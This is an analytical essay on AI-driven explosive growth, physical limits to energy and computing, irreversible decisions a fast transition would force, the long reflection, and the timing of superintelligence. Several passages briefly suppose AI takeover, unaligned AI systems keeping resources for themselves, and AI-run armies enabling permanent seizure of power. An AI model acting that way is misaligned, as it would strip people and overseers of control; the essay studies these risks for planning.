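If growth accelerated smoothly, the rise would be visible before growth became explosive. MacAskill's side needs US growth of roughly 15 percent by the end of 2033 to win its bet. To rise that far from 2.2 percent, the growth rate would have to double about every 2.6 years, passing 4 percent around the end of 2028 and approaching 7 percent by the end of 2030. For world growth to rise from 3 to 30 percent by 2042, it would have to reach about 6 percent in 2031.

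The table lists results by the end of 2030 that would favour either ordinary growth or a path towards explosive growth. The task figures come from the modest and extreme scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, and the other thresholds are rough judgments.

| US measure | Latest | Favours ordinary growth | Favours a path to explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over a year | About 2.2% | Below 3% | 7% or more, and rising |
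| Growth in output per hour over a year | 2.4% | Below 3% | Above 5% for two years running |
| Work tasks done with AI | About 1.4% | About 4% | 30% or more |
| Computers, telecoms equipment and data centres, share of GDP | 2.5% | Back towards 1.3% | Above 5% |
| Workers' share of business output | 52.7% | Above 50% | Below 45% |

Investment above 5 percent of GDP with productivity growth still below 3 percent would suggest that companies had built too much or that weak links were holding back the benefits. Productivity growth of 3 to 5 percent would mean AI was an unusually valuable technology, but would not show that growth was becoming self-reinforcing, because partial automation could produce that rate for a few years before growth fell back.

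An intelligence explosion could begin without changing any of these figures at first. Earlier signs would be the price of AI falling faster, or AI companies making as much progress in three months as they used to make in a year. An industrial explosion should appear in manufacturing, where output per hour has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019. Several years of annual growth above 10 percent in that measure would be hard to explain without much more capable robots.

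## How soon could technology approach its limits?

Explosive growth would have to end because the matter and energy within reach are finite. Technology could be close to its physical limits by then, or still far from them. People who expect technological maturity usually assume that continued research will eventually achieve it, and then ask how much sooner it could happen with AI.

### The technological completion conjecture

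In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, even if nobody yet knows how to build it.

Bostrom reasons that research priorities affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does. If nobody funds one approach to slowing ageing, for example, another may achieve the same result, or better instruments and theory may eventually make the neglected approach possible with very little effort.

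As Bostrom notes, the conjecture would be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop however long people tried. It would also be false if research in general continued but people never developed some technology they could have developed, perhaps because of a permanent worldwide ban. The condition that research continues might also not hold, since a catastrophe or a deliberate decision could end research altogether.

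Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no date. It is as compatible with maturity in 100,000 years as with maturity in 100.

### Why growth at today's rate is temporary

Holden Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that even ordinary growth must be a brief phase. At 2 percent a year, the world economy would become about 3 × 10^70 times larger in 8,200 years. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nothing could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes an earlier version of this argument by Hanson, in which output doubles every 15 years for 10,000 years. Each atom would then have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

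Growth of 30 percent a year would reach the same point sooner, in about 620 years. Karnofsky calculates that the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years.

In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky responds to the common objection that value can grow without using more material, as when a song or medicine improves. He imagines a year in which every second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. That year would be worth about 3 × 10^7 times current annual world output. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person living such a year, the economy would reach that total value in about 9,000 years at 2 percent annual growth. Karnofsky gives 9,150 years because he counted ten times too many seconds in a year. After another 1,200 years of growth at the same rate, each of those lives would have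 to be 20 billion times better.

Karnofsky accepts that this is not a proof. He assumes that an economy 10^70 times larger is 10^70 times more valuable. But statisticians measure growth by comparing nearby years, and multiplying thousands of these comparisons together may not produce a meaningful number. Measured growth could perhaps continue for longer than he thinks, although technology would still face physical limits.

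Karnofsky's argument that growth cannot continue at its current rate forever is convincing about the very long run, but it implies little about this century. After a thousand years of 2 percent growth, the economy would be about 400 million times its present size, which is still far short of one present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy. Growth could also fade gradually without ever becoming explosive. Karnofsky lists stagnation and collapse as alternatives to an explosion.

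### How quickly growth would use up the available energy

Energy sets a much closer limit than the number of atoms. People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions. If energy use grows at a steady rate, the time until it reaches one of these ceilings is:

years = ln(ceiling / current use) / ln(1 + growth rate)

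| Growth in energy use per year | First year above all sunlight reaching Earth | First year above the Sun's total output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 398 | 1,345 |
| 3% | 307 | 1,035 |
| 10% | 95 | 321 |
| 30% | 35 | 117 |
| 100% | 14 | 45 |

In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy (2022) assumes that energy use grows 2.3 percent a year because that means a tenfold increase each century, roughly the historical pace. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and he calculates that the waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Fusion power and solar power beamed down from space would not avoid this problem, but solar panels on the ground largely would, since most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the planet anyway.

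The practical limit on energy use on Earth is lower than the total sunlight the planet receives. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), Damon Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the land would supply about 6 × 10^15 watts, 300 times current use. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, it would reach that level after about 22 years.

Energy use can grow more slowly than output. Murphy reports that the energy used per dollar of world output has been falling by about 1.1 percent a year. But if output grew by 30 percent a year, efficiency gains at that pace would delay reaching the energy ceiling, otherwise 35 years away, by less than two years. Efficiency can also improve only so far. Electric motors already turn 80–90 percent of the energy they use into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light.

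The economy could instead shift towards things that need little energy, but Murphy doubts that this could continue indefinitely. If physical goods make up half the economy and stop growing while total output rises tenfold each century, their share falls to 5 percent after a hundred years and 0.5 percent after two hundred. Food and energy would then be almost free, and Murphy objects that one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

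The economist Noah Smith, in *Murphy's Law*, replies that air is also essential and finite, yet nobody corners the market in it. The comparison is imperfect. Air is free because there is far more of it than anyone needs, whereas energy would be scarce once it reached its ceiling. Scarce energy would eventually limit output if the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is below one. Smith instead expects growth to end when people are satisfied with what they have, perhaps because they have learned to modify their own desires.

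### The industrial explosion

An economy can approach these ceilings quickly only if it can build power stations, factories and machines quickly. It would do so in an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, divides this explosion into three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Then autonomous systems of robots and factories copy themselves without human labour. Finally, machines build products with atomic precision.

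*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the speed of the second phase from government input-output tables, which record what 402 US industries buy from one another. Other tables give the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace the workers, then uses a method by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

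Physical output could double roughly every year with 2017 production methods and no new technology. The table adds variations on this estimate from the article and from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a more technical post in the same series.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | About 1 year |
| All output reinvested, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
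| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Robots and computing ten times as expensive, equipment used no more intensively than now | Just over 2 years |

The post describes the one-year figure as in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar (2025). It is faster than most of the earlier AK examples because people consume nothing and the economy is mainly heavy industry. In the AK formula, a saving rate of 100 percent, a capital–output ratio of one and depreciation of 5 percent give growth of 95 percent a year. Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, since the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. Explosive physical growth might therefore look smaller in economic statistics.

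It would also start slowly. Today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double once AI can do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that the number of humanoid robots would have to grow by 73.5 percent a year from 2025 to match the human population by 2050. That means doubling about every 15 months for 25 years, not much slower than Binder's maximum rate.

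Binder's method works well for checking whether a particular input would limit growth. Mining, for instance, is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost barely matter. Oil is an exception, because building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining reserves. The method is less informative about the most complex products. Readers of the first post suggested that advanced chips could be the main obstacle, since their supply chain is complicated and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment required, but acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that data for a broad industry category might not reveal the problem.

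The one-year doubling time also depends on AI and robots being able to do every necessary job, and on owners choosing to reinvest most of what they produce. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), fairly commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

### Could machines copy themselves as fast as living things?

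Better technology might make industry double much faster than once a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points to living things as evidence. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and one species of bacterium can double in less than ten minutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that engineers, unlike evolution, can make large short-term sacrifices to build infrastructure that later allows faster copying.

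According to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), how fast an organism can copy itself may be limited by how fast chemical reactions can build new molecules, if energy is plentiful, or by how fast the organism can extract energy from its surroundings, if energy is scarce. Some bacteria in the crust beneath the deep sea are thought to take years to double.

Industrial growth currently seems to be limited mainly by energy. Binder estimates that in an economy powered by solar farms, the power sector would take about 1.6 years to produce enough electricity to replace itself. Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades. In Part 4 of his series, he designs a panel that resembles agricultural plastic sheeting and lasts one year, with iron-air batteries to store power overnight. Including factories, power lines and transport delays,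 he estimates that this energy system could double in between ten days and a month.

These are the shortest doubling times that the design allows, and they apply only to energy. Binder assumes decades of engineering advances, including solar materials and catalysts that have not yet proved durable enough. He also thinks robots, vehicles and chips may take longer to copy than power systems. Algae can double in a couple of hours, which shows that very fast copying is physically possible. But they cannot generate electricity or send power over long distances, so they do not show that a factory able to make chips could copy itself that quickly.

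### How much room is left in computing?

Researchers have estimated the distance to the limits most explicitly in computing. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) measure this distance in effective compute, the software-adjusted quantity from the GATE model.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which limits the energy efficiency of conventional chips. A joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. At roughly ten erasures per arithmetic operation, a chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times as many as today's chips. The energy efficiency of current chip designs could probably improve only about 200-fold. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed the Landauer limit.

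The software limit is much less certain. Davidson and his co-authors start with the rough 100,000-fold gap in learning efficiency between AI and the brain. They multiply this by a further gain of between 10^4 and 10^12 because the brain is not optimal either, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is a blind search. They take the middle of that range, 10^8, for a total of 10^13.

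We can combine these distances with recent growth rates to estimate how many years they might take to cover. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year, computation per dollar improves 1.5-fold, and hardware investment grows 2.5-fold.

| Source of growth | Room for improvement | Years at the recent rate |
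|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^13 | 27 |
| Energy efficiency of chips | 3 × 10^6 | 37 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 3 × 10^5 | 14 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | A further 10^9 | A further 23 |

The last column is an illustration, since progress usually slows near a limit and the growth rate for chips refers to cost instead of energy. Still, it shows that computing could come close to maturity within a few decades if current trends continued, even if AI did not speed up research. Those trends may well not continue, because investment cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long unless the whole economy also grows very fast.

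A civilisation might have nearly optimal chips without being technologically mature overall. It might still be unable to reverse ageing or send a working factory to another star. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues say that superintelligence, which they define as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything, would not be omnipotent. They say it might not be able to cure ageing or build Dyson spheres, which would capture most of a star's light.

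### From human-level AI to maturity

Estimates of the time between human-level AI and overall maturity are much weaker than estimates of doubling times. Karnofsky's figures of 250 years and 20 years are upper limits on how long growth could last at particular speeds, whatever ends it, rather than predictions of when maturity will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is more likely than not to produce a century of technological progress in a decade, but they don't estimate how much progress would then remain before maturity. Genewein and colleagues expect progress to follow an S-shaped curve, speeding up and then flattening, and think it will remain hard to predict when or at what level it will flatten.

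If technological maturity is a thousand years away at today's pace, reaching it would take a hundred years at a rate of one century of progress per decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, with more than three centuries of progress in a decade, would shorten that to about thirty years if that pace lasted. If maturity is instead ten thousand years away at today's pace, the times become a thousand years and about three hundred. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so expecting maturity within a century or so means guessing how much remains to be discovered as well as making a forecast about AI.

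Slow experiments could delay technological maturity more than economic growth, because an economy can grow by copying what already works, while maturity also requires solving the hard problems. If a treatment for ageing needed twenty successive trials of five years each, the trials would take a century no matter how many AI researchers worked on them. Simulations and early biological signs of success could shorten each trial, but researchers would first have to show that they were reliable.

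A mature civilisation need not have carried out large engineering projects, but engineers may still have to test the technology for them. An interstellar probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star, and its first report would take another four years to reach Earth. Tests within the solar system could settle most of the engineering questions sooner.

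Unknown physics makes it hard to say where the limits are. Bostrom describes a method that the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physical laws to study machines that nobody can yet build. It can show some of what a mature civilisation could do. But undiscovered physics might allow more, and discovering it might require enormous experiments, so a civilisation could be close to maturity without being able to tell.

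Ideas may also become too hard to find before technology reaches its limits. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the returns to research in the US economy is 0.32. With those returns, if cumulative research effort rose 8,500-fold, as much as energy use would have to grow to match all the sunlight reaching Earth, the level of technology would rise only about 18-fold, equivalent to about 290 years of progress at 1 percent a year. More efficient computing could supply far more research effort than this, but the returns might also fall as the remaining problems got harder.

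Growth could therefore be explosive and still stop far short of technological maturity. If robots copied existing factories and industry doubled every year, after eight years it would be about 250 times its present size and use nearly as much energy as solar panels on all the land could supply. Copper might run short earlier unless engineers found substitutes, because covering the land with even Binder's lightweight solar system would take more than three times the world's known copper resources. Binder expects AI to transform production long before such limits matter, because AI researchers would soon vastly outnumber human ones. But if research stalled or governments restricted it, the economy could become enormous while still using roughly the technology of the 2020s.

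## Which long-run decisions would a fast transition force?

A fast transition would leave governments less time for decisions that are very hard to undo, such as who may own asteroids or what rights AI systems have. How much time they would lose depends on how fast the transition is and which decisions can safely wait.

### A century of decisions in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 running at ten times its actual speed. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote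 after the real crisis that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different course, "filled with far more risks".

The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. If everything sped up equally, Kennedy would also think ten times as fast and history would turn out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second version, in which the century still takes a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would then have a tenth of the time to understand the same inventions.

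Technology would also advance faster than institutions are scheduled to respond. If it advanced at ten times the usual pace, a president would face forty years' worth of new technology in a four-year term. A law that took two years to pass would be regulating technology that was, by today's standards, twenty years out of date.

Leaders would probably have more time for each decision than the Cuban example suggests. Kennedy's deadline depended largely on when the Soviet missiles would be ready to fire, and faster research alone would not have changed that. If technology advanced ten times faster, crises would come closer together, so the same few leaders would have less time to learn about each one. The crises themselves would be shorter only if weapons and opponents also moved faster, as they might if AI ran factories and armies.

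### Which decisions would be hard to reverse?

Lock-in happens when a decision or arrangement becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fast transition to force several such decisions, each with a deadline for a different reason.

A fast transition could force a decision about **who may claim resources in space**. Almost all of the Sun's energy misses Earth, so industry in space could eventually dwarf industry on the ground. The first country to get there could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and is still powerful largely because of that land. The same problem arises on a larger scale with other stars, because if a star system is easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it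 first may keep it indefinitely.

Rules about space would have to be agreed before one country or company no longer needs anyone else's consent, because until then other countries could still enforce a ban on seizing resources. Existing law also matters, because the last major space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027, which could set precedents for much larger claims later.

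**The status of digital minds.** Companies may create vast numbers of AI systems before anyone knows whether such systems can be conscious. Governments would then have to decide whether an AI system may own property, refuse work or choose to be switched off. Waiting would make it harder to grant these systems rights, because the industry that owns them would have strong reasons to resist. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible outcome to the treatment of factory-farmed chickens, which people breed in enormous numbers for productivity.

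Granting rights too early could be just as hard to reverse. If each AI system had one vote, most political power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest. A system whose copies doubled every month would outnumber eight billion people in less than three years, and the copies could then vote down any attempt to change the rule.

**Concentration of power.** Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An automated army and bureaucracy would remove this check. The deadline for preventing this could come early, since people trying to seize power could use AI well short of superintelligence.

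Agreements to share power are also easier to reach before anyone knows who will win, because the winner has nothing to gain from such a deal afterward. Suppose two countries compete to build superintelligence, and one has a 20 percent chance of ending up in control of everything. It should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources, because the first fifth is worth far more to it than the last. Its rival has a similar reason to insure itself against losing.

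**Values and commitments built into AI.** Past regimes eventually lost the loyalty of their supporters or lost out to rivals. AI systems whose values never changed would stay loyal, and a world government would have no rivals. AI could also keep enforcing a treaty after both sides had come to regret it.

### What could people leave until later?

An obvious response is to first make sure that superintelligent AI does what people intend, then let it solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much better. They would also mostly postpone work on nanotechnology and on technology for changing people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late in the transition.

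They would start now on any problem that will arrive before AI can help with it, or whose best solutions will stop being available before then. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and AI may not shorten the negotiations much. Work now can also make good advice available sooner. In 2025, officials in sensitive parts of the US and British governments could not easily use the best AI models, so in a crisis a government might have been unable to use excellent advice that was available in principle.

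*Which questions can't we punt* (2026), a forum post about AI strategy research, recommends postponing much more. It proposes focusing on the period before AI and additional human attention have raised the world's capacity for strategic research to 100 times its present level. Its rough guess is that this is five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. It advises researchers to assume that a question about later periods can wait unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise, but still to make a quick first attempt at it in case the added capacity never arrives.

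| Question | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | *Which questions can't we punt* |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Start now | Start now on near-term risks, but leave coups that would require very strong AI |
| Claims on space resources | Start now, while countries are setting precedents | Mostly leave until later |
| Digital minds | Start research on rights now | Leave the details, but study timing and which early decisions might stick |
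| Takeover by AI | Start now | Start with systems below superintelligence, and mostly leave the rest |

The disagreement about space is smaller than it looks, because MacAskill and Moorhouse also do not want to divide up the galaxy now. They suggest an international agreement not to send missions beyond the Solar System without broad consent, which would give people time to get better advice. This seems a good use of early effort, because countries would give up almost nothing by agreeing while none of them can launch such missions. Agreement would be much harder to reach once one of them could.

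One comment on the post puts numbers on the case for waiting. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a topic before anyone needs the answer, and otherwise no AI help at all. Work done now then keeps about half its value:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5

If there is a 90 percent chance that AI will help later, work done now keeps about 11 percent of its value. Topics often differ in importance by more than a factor of two, so a 50 percent chance of help is not enough reason to drop an important topic, though a 90 percent chance often would be.

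People before the Industrial Revolution could safely have predicted that there would be far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. It is less clear how often anyone could be 90 percent sure of a prediction like this. AI might become good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy, the people who need AI advice might not have access to it, or the decision might come sooner than expected. The worry about philosophy seems the most serious, because a computer cannot check answers to questions about rights or the distribution of power. AI could therefore force decisions on these questions before it can give good advice about them.

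Some preparation also depends mostly on things other than thinking. A system for detecting new diseases needs equipment and staff, and a political coalition needs time to form. Later research would not make up for starting these too late.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal is to postpone the largest decisions for centuries or more. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. In the first, people reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential) to a low level and keep it there. In the second, which Ord calls the long reflection, they spend a long time working out what to aim for. They wait until the third stage to take bold steps that could lock in the course of the future.

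In an interview quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He argues that even careful moral thinkers have made terrible mistakes, such as Aristotle's defense of slavery, and that people today are probably making mistakes just as serious. Settling other stars could spread those mistakes across the galaxy. If humanity might last for billions of years, 10,000 years of thought would be a short delay by comparison.

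Hanson argues against a long reflection in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that ordinary life is already full of irreversible change, because many small choices push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to social changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such change for centuries would require far stronger control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and he thinks it would amount to a "world government". He also argues that people would get used to a static world and that many would come to prefer it. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it from ever ending.

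Ord replied, in comments on Wei Dai's 2026 essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, that Hanson was attacking a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. Ord said that only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, would wait, and that people could take each one after establishing that its risk was low or unavoidable. Hanson's reading is still understandable, since *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, another discussion of the proposal, describes a period in which humanity avoids "making any irreversible decisions".

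Someone still has to decide which changes count as radical. In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant suggested forbidding only changes that are irreversible even in principle and allowing those that are extremely hard to reverse. Hanson answered that with enough effort and coordination people could perhaps reverse anything short of extinction, so the rule might forbid almost nothing.

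Ord's narrower version avoids most of Hanson's objection about everyday change, but it still requires worldwide enforcement for a very long time. Enforcement would be easier for some technologies than for others. Few people alive today would gain from a mission to another galaxy, so a ban on such missions might hold. Another participant in the forum discussion doubted that governments could fund research on Alzheimer's disease and then forbid any treatment that let people live beyond 120. Superintelligence would be at least as tempting, because whoever built it first could gain money and military power.

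### Does the reflection come too late?

Another problem, according to Stocker, is that before the reflection could begin, people would have to make many of the irreversible choices it is supposed to examine. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power. People might also have to enhance their intelligence to do the philosophy well, and greatly extend their lives to stay committed to a project lasting thousands of years.

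He adds that the arrangement would be unstable. If the first group to settle the galaxy gained an enormous advantage, each group would have a reason to leave early, especially if others seemed likely to do the same. Preventing such a race might require authoritarian institutions, which would be another irreversible step.

*Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that these trade-offs make it a mistake to treat safety and reflection as separate stages. Ord accepts that the strict order is a simplification. He compares it to putting out fires and building fire defences before settling down to think, and expects people to discover and avoid further dangers along the way. This is a reasonable answer if the early steps are modest, such as a treaty that limits nuclear weapons, which leaves far more options open than a world government does. But the more dangerous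 the world becomes, the more drastic the steps needed to make it safe, and a fast transition could make it dangerous quickly.

AI might shorten the reflection enough to avoid many of these problems. Stocker considers a rough estimate that all human thinking to date took about 10^36 operations. A planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 operations a second, so it could repeat that thinking in a millionth of a second. Even a far smaller machine might finish the reflection in days, before rivals had much reason to end it early.

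Stocker has two doubts about this. Humanity could make its irreversible mistakes while building the machine. He also questions whether moral philosophy is a calculation that goes faster with more computing power. Great works of philosophy came out of particular times and pressures, and several good ways of organising society may be incompatible, so there may be no single answer for a computer to find.

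Dai is also sceptical that more thinking is enough. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that people are bad at philosophy, overconfident about it and easy to manipulate, so AI that sincerely helped them reflect could still lead them astray. He has more hope for the slow, poorly understood process by which societies have made moral progress, and wants to preserve the conditions for it. Ord largely agrees and sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing.

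Both of them think the process should happen before anyone builds superintelligence, and Ord would ideally give it thousands of years. If superintelligence is a few years away, as some forecasters now expect, this reflection is possible only if governments stop AI development almost immediately. If superintelligence is centuries away, much of the reflection could happen through ordinary politics and scholarship.

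### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano expects explosive growth and approximate technological maturity within 50 to 100 years, and possibly much sooner. He has proposed a way for people to take their time thinking even while the economy grows quickly. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, in which they make money, win elections and fight wars. Competition can change people's values, because those who adopt whatever beliefs help them win tend to gain influence.

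Stopping competition altogether would be very difficult, since even ordinary investment gives someone an advantage later. Christiano would instead have AI systems compete on people's behalf. Suppose two rival countries each have AI systems that run their industry and protect their citizens. The economy might double every year, but the citizens could lead fairly familiar lives and spend decades deciding what they wanted before telling their AI systems how to use the accumulated resources.

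The proposal depends on solving alignment, because AI systems with goals of their own would keep the resources for themselves. Aligned systems would also have to be strong enough to shield people from the effects of the competition. Even then, Christiano expects persuasion to be a problem. People need to talk to each other to learn and to resolve disagreements, but they can also use those conversations to manipulate each other. Groups could deliberate separately for a while, but they would learn less from one another.

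Separation would also remove a benefit of competition, which is that communities that reason badly usually lose influence to communities that reason better. Under Christiano's proposal, a community would keep its resources however strange its conclusions became. Dai worries that good habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest and economic rivalry, and would decay without such pressure. Neither had data on how much of the future's potential value would be lost to failures of deliberation, but in their exchange Christiano guessed roughly a fifth and Dai more than half.

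It is also unclear how long people could spend deciding. Christiano had imagined people deliberating for at least ten years, perhaps a generation, before anyone settled space, but later said that even this might be unrealistic. He thought it more likely that AI systems would quickly negotiate agreements to protect people who took longer to decide. Such agreements would have to guarantee everyone's property and safety for a long time, so the proposal still requires at least one early commitment that is hard to reverse, though a much smaller one than a world government that controls all new technology.

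### A one-month pause

In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a far shorter interruption. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, and would use technical benchmarks and an expert panel to confirm when AI had crossed it. The United States would then pause development of the most advanced AI for one month and hold an international convention. The threshold should come early enough to avoid catastrophe but late enough for AI to help with the deliberations.

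A month is far too short to settle who owns space or what rights digital minds have, but it might be enough to agree on temporary rules and on whether to continue the pause. If each extension lasted only a month and needed a new agreement, the pause would end by default. This would largely address Hanson's fear that a small group could prolong the reflection forever, though it would also let any important country end the pause by refusing to renew it. Countries outside the agreement could use each month to catch up.

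Temporary rules can also give someone a permanent advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a country or company with a brief lead could convert it into lasting dominance. A government might use emergency powers and AI surveillance to stay in office for a few years while it builds a loyal automated army. It would then no longer need emergency powers to stay in office. More advanced AI might not restore the balance of power, because the same government would control it. A short pause would therefore need rules about who controls the most capable AI during the pause and what happens to any special powers when it ends.

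### If growth stays ordinary or lock-in is weak

At 3 percent growth, the world economy takes 78 years to grow tenfold, compared with less than nine at 30 percent. At the slower rate, claims on space resources would lose most of their urgency, because industry in space could dwarf industry on Earth within decades only if machines could rapidly build more machines. Concentration of power and the status of digital minds depend more on what AI can do than on output. A government could automate its police while the economy grew by 3 percent, and a company could run millions of possibly conscious systems with little effect on GDP. These decisions would also become less urgent if growth stayed low because AI was disappointing, but they might not if the cause was regulation or slow construction.

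The case for postponing questions would weaken if AI never greatly increased research capacity, because people who had left the questions for AI advisers would have to answer them without much help, although they would have more time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much of the preparation they recommend has little downside if no explosion comes, and compare it to buying home insurance before there is any smoke. This is fair for research, or for helping officials use AI. Hanson's objection does not depend on fast growth, since a few decades of ordinary change can transform a society irreversibly.

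Early mistakes would do less lasting harm if lock-in were weaker. An arrangement with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year is more likely than not to be gone within 70 years. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, its annual chance of collapse could be no higher than about 1 in 14,000. No government has come close to lasting that long, and nobody has tested whether AI could make one so durable. A dictatorship would need AI systems that stayed loyal through every upgrade, which requires much better control over their goals than developers have now.

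The same arithmetic applies to the long reflection, which would also have to survive for thousands of years. If people cannot make any institution last that long, both an eternal dictatorship and an orderly 10,000-year debate are ruled out. Some outcomes would last without anyone maintaining them, including extinction and probably the launch of a probe to another galaxy at close to the speed of light, since nothing launched later could easily catch it. Even if lock-in by governments turned out to be weak, there would still be a strong case for delaying steps that could lead to such outcomes.

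## Is it better to decide early, wait, or slow the transition?

Even if nothing goes wrong, delaying a risky step means that wealth and better medicine arrive later, and people die in the meantime. A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe or a bad lock-in by enough to outweigh this harm. The reduction needed depends mainly on whose lives count.

### If only people alive today count

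About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. Waiting another year then saves lives on balance if:

yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe > yearly death rate × chance of success

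The chance of success matters because superintelligence would have saved the people who die during a delay only if it had gone well. With a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the break-even reduction in risk is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6 percentage points a year. Waiting a year for safety research would be well worth it if the research cut the risk from 20 to 18 percent, but not if it cut the risk only to 19.8 percent.

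Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent, so the 97 percent limit depends on a cure for ageing.

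If people can also choose to wait, the best delay in Bostrom's model is:

delay = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) / (m − n)]

Here p is today's risk of catastrophe and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m before superintelligence and n afterwards.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its level | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
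| By 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| By 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. A short delay is enough if research is fast, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

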